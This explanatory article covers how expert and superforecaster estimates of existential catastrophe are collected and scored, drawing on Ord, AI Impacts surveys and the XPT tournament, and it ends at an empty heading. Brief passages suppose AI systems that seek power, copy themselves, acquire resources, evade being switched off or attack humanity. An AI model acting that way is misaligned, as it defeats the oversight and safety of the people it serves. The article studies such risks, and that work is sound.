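# Expert probability estimates for existential catastrophe: who is asked and what the numbers are worth

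## What is an expert credence?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. There is no record of past ones to count, so estimates of their probability mostly come from asking nuclear analysts, biologists, machine-learning researchers, philosophers, and people who have done well at predicting political events. One of the best-known estimates is from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six in *The Precipice* (2020). The number drew headlines, and Stern (2023) noted in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* that the Australian politician Andrew Leigh had recently mentioned it in a speech.

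Toby Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that one in six is his "best guess" at the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact. Unlike the odds for a die, this number can't be checked against past trials. Ord had tried to keep such guesses separate from figures that scientists would stand behind, and he did not expect his evidence to compel readers to accept the same numbers. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes the caption to his table of estimates, where he warns that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For the total, that means anything from about 6% to 50%. The one in six also assumes that people will wake up to the dangers and act. If they carried on mostly ignoring them, Ord would say one in three.

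An expert's probability estimate is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Elicitation is the procedure for getting someone to state a credence as a number. Ord questioned himself, survey researchers send out questionnaires, and tournament organisers may also have participants argue for months and offer them prize money.

### Counting, modelling and judging

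An insurer who quotes a price to a new driver also relies on a probability, but gets it by counting past accidents. As Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the insurer takes a group of similar drivers, such as those who live in the same city, perhaps narrows it by age and type of car, and looks up how many of them had accidents. That group is the reference class, the set of past cases that the analyst treats as similar enough to supply a base rate. Someone still has to choose the reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of dataset might change an accident estimate by about 20%, an error an insurer can tolerate.

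*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because that is how often women with her gene mutation develop it. Other doctors might have put her in a different group and arrived at a different number. Höltgen argues that every probability, even the odds on a casino's dice, depends in this way on somebody's decision about what to leave out. Still, anyone who doubts the accident figure can count more accidents.

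Large asteroid impacts are too rare to count like that. But scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can model how frequency falls as impact energy rises and extend the relation to impacts larger than any observed. They also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of an asteroid more than ten kilometres across hitting Earth is about one in 1.5 million in an average century. He put the chance in the coming century at no more than a hundredth of that, because astronomers have plotted the orbits of the large ones they know about and none is heading for Earth.

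That covers the impact itself, but Ord goes back to judgement on whether people could survive the aftermath on stockpiled food. His estimate for asteroids and comets together, one in a million, is therefore a credence that draws on a good deal of astronomy.

There are no past cases to count and no tested model for estimating the risk from a machine more intelligent than its makers. Ord gets his one in ten for AI by multiplying two credences, a 50% chance that someone builds such a machine this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

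Statisticians call the two ends of this range the frequentist and Bayesian views of probability. Frequentists treat a probability as how often something happens over many repetitions, while Bayesians treat it as how strongly someone believes it will happen and use Bayes' theorem to update it on new evidence. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates across 13 kinds of hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, and report that Bayesian notions dominate the field. They add that anyone who offers such a probability has to give reasons for it, so that others can challenge those reasons.

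### Three kinds of catastrophe

The headline of Stern's article uses "human extinction" where Ord wrote "existential catastrophe", and Wiblin did the same when he introduced Ord's table on the podcast. The terms are easy to confuse, but the two outcomes have different probabilities.

Extinction means that no humans are left. Existential catastrophe is a broader term, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That could also come about through an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. On his definition, the catastrophe happens when humanity passes the point of no return, which in the case of climate change might be long before the worst effects arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which the review *Extinction of the human species* repeats, includes the loss of humanity's potential for "desirable" development. Deciding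 what is desirable requires a value judgement, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether a more purely descriptive definition is possible.

Global catastrophe has no agreed threshold. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the largest forecasting exercise on these questions so far, it meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

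The XPT's forecasters came from two groups, domain experts and superforecasters. A domain expert is someone chosen for knowledge of a subject, such as nuclear policy or machine learning. The XPT's experts typically came from academic departments, research labs and think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). A superforecaster is someone chosen for a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on questions resolving within about two years. The term comes from research on political forecasting by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also helped to organise the XPT. In their journal paper on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) called the two groups specialists and generalists. As the title indicates, both groups supplied subjective probabilities.

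The median domain expert gave a 20% chance of global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Reporting the catastrophe figure as the chance of extinction therefore overstates the experts' estimate more than threefold and the superforecasters' ninefold.

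Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently think it is more likely than existential catastrophe as a whole. Existential catastrophe could be more or less likely than an event that meets the XPT's 10% threshold, because either can happen without the other. A permanent worldwide tyranny might ruin humanity's prospects with comparatively few deaths, while a plague could kill a billion people in two years and leave the survivors able to rebuild. Ord's one in six is nearly three times the experts' 6%, but the two estimates are not directly comparable because he also counted collapse and dystopia, and his hundred years run past 2100. Such differences in definition are common in this literature. Beard and colleagues found that some studies estimate the chance of extinction, others estimate the chance of a lesser collapse, and some do not specify how bad the event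 would have to be.

### Scoring a forecast

If a forecaster gives rain a 17% chance and it rains, that proves very little, but many such forecasts can be checked together. In Stern's example, a good forecaster says "1 in 6" on many days, and it rains on about one in six of them. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. A forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 80% on five of the mornings, and it rains on four of those days. She says 20% on the other five, and it rains on one. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts show discrimination, which means that she gives higher probabilities to what happens than to what doesn't. Her forecasts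 average 68% for the wet days and 32% for the dry ones, while his average 50% for both. Stern treats discrimination as a matter of ranking and suggests reading Ord's table that way, with asteroids below climate change and both far below AI.

Höltgen's formal definition of calibration shows how much the idea leaves open. Write $p_i$ for each forecast and $y_i$ for each outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecasts are calibrated on a set of events if

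$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i.$$

Calibrated forecasts add up to the right number of events, but they don't necessarily show which events will happen. A third forecaster, who says 90% before every dry day and 10% before every wet one, passes this test over the ten days together because her forecasts add up to five, the number of wet days, even though she gets every day backwards. Höltgen says people often have in mind a narrower test, which groups forecasts of the same probability and checks each group separately. The third forecaster fails this test because rain should have followed nine in ten of her 90% forecasts, but it followed none.

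Forecasting tournaments therefore use scores that respond to calibration and discrimination together. The commonest is the Brier score, which *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) defines as the squared error between forecast and outcome:

$$B = (p - y)^2.$$

A lower score is better. A forecast of 80% scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if it rains and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if the day stays dry. Over the ten days, the forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.25, the one who tells likely wet days from likely dry ones averages 0.16, and the one who gets everything backwards averages 0.81.

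The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. As a penalty, it is

$$L = -\ln(\text{probability given to the actual outcome}).$$

Under the logarithmic rule, an 80% forecast of rain gets a penalty of $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ if it rains and $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ if it does not. The two rules differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, which is bad but possible to recover from. The logarithmic penalty is infinite, and as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no later success can make up for it. They say this is why the forecasting site Metaculus adopted the logarithmic score.

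Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting their actual credence. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let $q$ be what the forecaster believes and $r$ what she reports. Her expected score is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2$$
$$= (r-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Her report does not affect the second term. The first is zero when $r = q$ and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than what she believes raises her expected penalty. If she believes 30% and reports it, her expected penalty is 0.21; if she reports 10% to seem calm, it is 0.25.

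Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the organisers set her penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. If she believed the probability was 30%, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and only 0.30 for reporting zero. Such a rule would push everyone towards 0% or 100%.

### Why anyone asks

All of this scoring needs outcomes, and existential catastrophe has none to score against. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with extreme stakes and slow feedback on accuracy.

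Humanity's survival so far is some evidence about the risk of extinction. Ord points out that *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each, the chance of surviving this long would have been $0.99^{2000}$, or about two in a billion, so the natural risk is presumably well below 1% per century. Beard and colleagues caution that the historical record cannot include a catastrophe that would have prevented today's observers from existing, however probable it was. The argument also holds only if the hazards have not been growing, and it does not apply to engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century.

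Beard and colleagues argue that researchers and governments need some estimate of each outcome's probability to set priorities among dangers, or to weigh one risk against another when a technology has both good and harmful uses. Words are a poor substitute for numbers because they are vague. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book on these risks and describe them only as "serious" or "severe". A reader could take those words to mean a one-in-a-million risk, the sort that makes people wear a seatbelt on the way to the shops, or a much higher one.

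## What estimates have been collected?

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed attendees at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median, or middle, estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results* points out that this question was narrow because it left out AI catastrophes that stop short of extinction and any caused by less capable systems.

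Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's results on AI with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists another median of 5% from the Oxford survey, for the chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people. Taken literally, the two medians mean that any superintelligent AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone. It is at least as likely that respondents had a rough sense of the danger and gave the same round number twice.

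Ord published his estimate of one in six twelve years later. He gave one in ten for AI, about one in 30 for engineered pathogens, one in 1,000 for nuclear war and one in 10,000 for natural pandemics. AI therefore makes up about three-fifths of his total, which would be about 7% without it.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the AI risk into a chain of steps, each conditional on the ones before. He gave 65% to it becoming possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically, and 80% to strong incentives to build and deploy them. He then gave 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than versions that look attractive but would seek power in unintended ways. Finally, he gave 65% to some deployed systems seeking power with severe effects, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying these gives

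$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \approx 0.14.$$

His estimate fell to 5% once he included the further steps from that damage to a permanent catastrophe. Hadshar's list also includes James Fodor's estimate of 0.0005% by 2120, which is ten thousand times lower.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest series of surveys on AI. Its methods *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and asks them mostly about the pace of progress, with a few questions on how badly things could go.

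In the 2022 round, only 149 people estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5%. For 2023 the group widened its invitations from two publication venues to six. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 2,778 researchers took part, 15% of those contacted.

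In 2023 the same question went to 1,321 people, and the median was again 5%. Another 655 people answered a version limited to the next hundred years, and their median was also 5%. A third version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and the median of its 661 answers was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so it should not be more probable than all the ways combined. No individual gave inconsistent answers, though, because nobody saw more than one version.

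All three versions count severe disempowerment as well as extinction, which brings them closer to Ord's definition of existential catastrophe than to extinction alone. Two of the three set no deadline, so a respondent who answered 5% to either might have been thinking of 2050 or of 3000.

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people invited by mistake. The median estimate on the general question about AI advances had risen from 5% to 10%.

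Although the median doubled, the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People favour round numbers, so a median can stay the same for years and then jump. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51% did so across the three wordings combined. A small increase in that share, to just over half, was enough to move the median to the next popular answer.

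There was no consensus around that 10% median either. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in December 2024 a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. AI Impacts also thought that its survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it used to find people to invite. The answers were about 21 months old when the results appeared.

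### How the XPT worked

The AI Impacts surveys collect people's answers without discussion, whereas the XPT's organisers wanted participants to argue first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for experts to contribute knowledge of their subjects and superforecasters their skill at prediction, so that together they would converge on good forecasts.

Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters. Some accounts, including Hadshar's, swap the two numbers, but her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

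The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and after that in teams that mixed the two. In the last stage, they read summaries of other teams' arguments before finishing their forecasts. Everyone could revise until 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

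They forecast the risks of catastrophe and extinction for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, so it included cases where a few thousand survivors might in principle recover. The organisers also asked dozens of shorter-range questions, some of which they could score within two years.

Some questions ran to 2100, too late to pay forecasters based on the outcome. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. Each participant gave their own probability and also guessed what the other experts and the superforecasters would say, and the closest guesses earned the best scores. The organisers also awarded prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

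### What the two groups predicted

Experts put the total risk by 2100, from all causes, at 6% for extinction and 20% for catastrophe, while superforecasters put it at 1% and 9%. These totals are easily mistaken for estimates of AI risk. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, made this mistake when recalling the results on episode #200 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

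The median AI expert put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% and about 2%. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the medians for nuclear extinction were 0.55% among experts and 0.074% among superforecasters. Both groups put extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at about 0.004%, or one in 25,000. They may have agreed on this danger because it is the only one with a long geological and astronomical record.

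In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters differed most on AI. The ratio between their estimates was almost as large for nuclear extinction, where the experts' figure was about seven times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for AI.

The published median for nuclear risk among the 14 nuclear experts is 0.55%, but recalculating it from the raw data has produced 3%. There may be a mix-up in the recalculation, because 3% is also the AI experts' median for AI, and the medians for 2050 are nearly the same, at 1.2% and 1.1%. The published 0.55% is safer to quote.

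The main tournament excluded pathogens because the institute's funders worried that discussing them might spread dangerous information. In a later survey, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 was 0.01%. Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe from the same source is more than 300 times higher. His broader definition and the extra twenty years his estimate covers could explain that gap only under strong assumptions about civilisational collapse.

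The two groups disagreed even more about the near future. For AI extinction by 2030, the experts gave 0.02% and the superforecasters 0.0001%, a ratio of 200 to one. For extinction by 2050, the ratio was about 37 to one.

Some of this gap comes from doubt about whether very capable AI will arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as deeply, had arrived by 2070. The median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The experts' median was still six times as high.

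The rest of the disagreement appears in the teams' written arguments. Sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. The more worried forecasters replied that a hostile system could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies nobody has invented yet, and would need to succeed only once. They thought people would give AI control of critical systems because it would be much more efficient.

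Although the superforecasters gave lower probabilities for AI, both groups gave it the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only once, in the final survey, when dividing a hypothetical $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters may have seen work on AI risk as underfunded at the margin.

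### Four months of argument

Karger and colleagues report that after four months of discussion, with money on offer for good arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome is likely to embarrass them.

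Some evidence supports this. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Both findings are only about this group, though, and the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade.

Participants who commented under the institute's announcement blamed the format as well. One said his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls, because he doubted that people could discuss such complex questions well in comment threads. Many of the experts also dropped out before the end.

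The institute tested some of these explanations in a later study of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. Their estimates hardly changed, even though Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end the participants largely understood each other's arguments. He concluded that lack of engagement was not the main problem, but one could still argue that much more time might have helped.

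He had hoped to trace the dispute to different expectations about the next few years, because then events would settle it. The researchers looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds, and asked each participant how much learning each answer by 2030 would change their estimate. On average over the possible answers, the best crux would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

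One of these cruxes shows why the expected movement was so small. Participants considered whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR reached that conclusion, but they gave this only a 1% chance. A 1% chance of a 0.9-point rise adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the expected movement.

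Karger thinks the evidence favours two other explanations, different expectations about the long run and different general views of the world. The XPT gives some support to the second, because people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. That pattern fits a general belief that the world is fragile better than it fits any view about how AI systems work.

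The two groups also agreed more than the headline figures suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI able to outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant areas would exist by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broad set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and the loss of half the population with a large fall in wellbeing. The worried group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. But these outcomes include much more than extinction, and forecasters have little practice at predicting events a thousand years ahead.

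### How far individuals disagree

A median can hide wide disagreement. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding those who answered exactly zero.

The most extreme answers may come from people who typed a long row of zeros to mean "practically impossible", so it helps to trim both ends. Among experts and superforecasters combined, excluding answers of exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%, still almost 400,000 times as high.

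On the 2100 question, most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones. Their estimates for extinction by 2030 spread over about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 specialists in general existential risk were closer together on the 2100 question, mostly within one or two orders of magnitude, but with so few people that could easily be chance.

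In the tournament, the top of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median estimate of total extinction risk was only about twice the bottom. This interval estimates where the median of a similar group would fall. It does not measure how much individual forecasters disagreed or how unsure each of them was, so it does not show that the true risk is known to within a factor of two.

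### Later studies

The Forecasting Research Institute later studied nuclear risk with the Open Nuclear Network, a nonprofit that works to reduce it. Nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that nuclear strikes would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and superforecasters gave a 1% chance.

The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the XPT, where a different group of superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, around 800 million people, by 2050. Any war that deadly would also kill more than 10 million, so the lower threshold should have received the higher probability. The XPT's five extra years can explain only part of the difference.

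The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts mainly about nearer-term developments. Portfolio reports the panel's forecast that generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030; the public's median forecast was 10%. But the panel's median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts also considered political harm, giving roughly a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That would fall far short of an inescapable dystopia, but it could be a step towards one, and people will be able to check the forecast.

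*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, who answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing how the others responded. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, where "catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The XPT's AI experts had given a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but their definition required hundreds of millions of deaths.

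Some of the highest estimates come from people who work on existential risk for a living. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%.

The table gives the main results. Ord's figure is a single estimate, and the rest are medians unless marked otherwise. Many rows describe different events or periods, so a higher percentage does not always mean a more pessimistic group.

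| Source | Year of estimate | People | Event | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Oxford conference participants | Extinction from superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% |
| Ord | 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe, any cause | 2120 | 1 in 6 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 149 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |
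| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Same | None | 5% |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | Same | None | 10% |
| XPT | 2022 | Experts; superforecasters | Extinction, any cause | 2100 | 6%; 1% |
| XPT | 2022 | Experts; superforecasters | Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 20%; 9% |
| XPT | 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3%; 0.38% |
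| XPT | 2022 | Experts; superforecasters | Extinction from nuclear war | 2100 | 0.55%; 0.074% |
| XPT | 2022 | Experts; superforecasters | Extinction from non-human causes | 2100 | About 0.004% for both |
| Nuclear study | 2024 | Nuclear experts; superforecasters | Nuclear strikes killing over 10 million | 2045 | 5%; 1% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 2025 | 272 AI experts | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks (group estimates) |
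| Summit survey | 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | Experts | Two more large democracies turn authoritarian, given rapid AI progress | 2040 | About 25% (group estimate) |

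## What makes someone an expert on an unprecedented event?

The XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at about eight times the superforecasters' figure. A reader who knows little about AI can't tell from the numbers which group to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls this the novice/expert problem. The novice doesn't trust her own opinions on the subject enough to judge the experts by them, and she has no time to become an expert. Goldman compares her to a juror who did not see the crime. The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and had good eyesight, and Goldman looks for similar checks on experts.

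Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and has the skill to answer new questions about it. Someone could know every published argument about whether AI will cause human extinction and still not meet this definition, because they could be badly wrong about whether it will. Goldman concedes that such a person is an expert in a weak sense. Specialists in existential risk are experts in at least this sense, but nobody can yet tell which of them meet the stronger definition.

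### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A novice can start with the experts' arguments. Only specialists can check some of the claims, which Goldman calls esoteric, but she can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, although Goldman warns that practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

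This test did not settle the dispute in the XPT, where each side had a reply to the other. Much of the dispute was about claims that anyone can understand, such as whether a hostile AI would bother to hunt down people in remote places, but these were no easier to settle because the specialists couldn't check them either.

Agreement from other experts looks more promising, but Goldman shows that its value depends on how they came to agree. Suppose two experts both believe some claim $H$, and write $X$ and $Y$ for the fact that each believes it. By Bayes' theorem, the novice should multiply her odds on $H$ by

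$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is what she learns from the first expert, and the second fraction is what the second expert adds. If the second expert believes whatever the first believes, the top and bottom of his fraction are both 1, and he adds nothing. He also adds nothing if he follows the first expert only 40% of the time, as long as he is no more likely to do so when the first expert is right than when the first expert is wrong.

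Suppose the first expert believes such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. A novice who gives one of these claims a 10% chance of being true should raise that to about 31% on learning that he believes it. If a second, equally reliable expert reached the same view independently, she should move to 64%, but if he just copied the first expert, she should stay at 31%.

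People who estimate extinction risk rarely do so independently. They read many of the same books and papers, and any XPT participant who had read *The Precipice* had already seen Ord's figures. The participants then spent months reading one another's arguments. Their agreement could still be informative, because an expert who looks hard for flaws in a colleague's reasoning and finds none has added evidence. But a reader can't tell from a median how many respondents did that.

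Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. A doctorate in virology shows that other virologists judged the holder competent in the field. Nobody could examine a candidate on the probability of extinction in the same way, because the examiners would have no correct answers to check against.

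Interests and biases are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. On extinction risk, though, there are interests on several sides. Researchers who study a danger need funders to take it seriously, while employees of an AI company may own shares that would lose value if governments restricted its products. Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, because a novice who asks for a second opinion will get the same bias again.

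Alvin Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. His example is the prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people today could only guess whether it is true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore recognise an astronomer's skill without learning astronomy, by seeing whether the astronomer's predictions come true.

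If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to check who had predicted it. Survival to 2100 would not show much about who was right either, since both the XPT's experts and its superforecasters expected humanity to survive. A novice therefore has to judge forecasters by their records on other kinds of question, which may or may not indicate how accurate they are about extinction.

### When experience produces skill

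Experience doesn't always improve judgment. By the early 1990s, researchers disagreed about how good experts were, and *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) traced the disagreement to the kinds of work they had studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied professions concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable.

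Shanteau found expertise among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, chess masters and insurance analysts, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses and physicians were on both lists because they were skilled at some tasks but not others.

Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a similar conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in people's intuitive judgements, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They had expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both thought that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues and enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Klein's fellow researchers studied some who could spot a dangerous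 infection before blood tests detected it, although the nurses couldn't at first explain how.

When either condition is missing, people still have intuitions, and these feel no different from reliable ones. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could foresee how each would do. His assessments were almost worthless as predictions of their results at the training school, but he still felt certain after learning this. An expert's confidence in an estimate of the chance of extinction therefore adds little evidence that the estimate is right.

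Weather forecasters have excellent conditions for learning. A forecaster who gives tomorrow a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) reports that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate, and that accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters. Kahneman and Klein note that even these experts do less well with hail.

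Someone who estimates the risk of nuclear war gets almost no feedback. Suppose an analyst works for 40 years. If the risk of war is 1% a year, she has a 67% chance of retiring without seeing one, and if it is 0.1% a year, she has a 96% chance. She will probably see no war in either case, so she can't learn much from its absence about which figure is right.

She does get feedback on some predictions, such as whether a government will test a missile or sign a treaty, and she may be very good at making them. Close calls are harder to learn from. Two analysts who know the same history may draw different lessons from the Cuban missile crisis, one that a nuclear war could easily start and the other that leaders step back in time. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasts in general must fail because large historical developments are too complex to predict.

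Their two conditions apply to intuition, but most people who estimate extinction risk would say they reason their way to a number. Engineers, for example, can work out by reasoning whether a new bridge will stand before anyone has built it. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of expert judgement about major accidents, describes three ways an expert might forecast better than other people: having information that others lack, understanding the causes, or being good at forecasting in general. Private information and general forecasting skill help most when past data are a useful guide, so for something new an expert has to rely on understanding the causes.

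Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but "only for well understood local causal mechanisms". Scientists can calculate how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will affect global temperature, but knowing the physics of the atmosphere doesn't make them good at predicting how governments will respond to climate change. Extinction estimates nearly always include a prediction of the second kind.

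Even engineers have to judge some risks they can't measure. Safety standards for critical systems set maximum failure rates so low that nobody could run a system long enough to demonstrate them. Rae and Alexander say that an expert who signs off on such a system is in practice endorsing its design and the process behind it, even if they express this as a probability. Similarly, a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% might mainly be expressing confidence that people and institutions usually cope.

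### Do experts know who the experts are?

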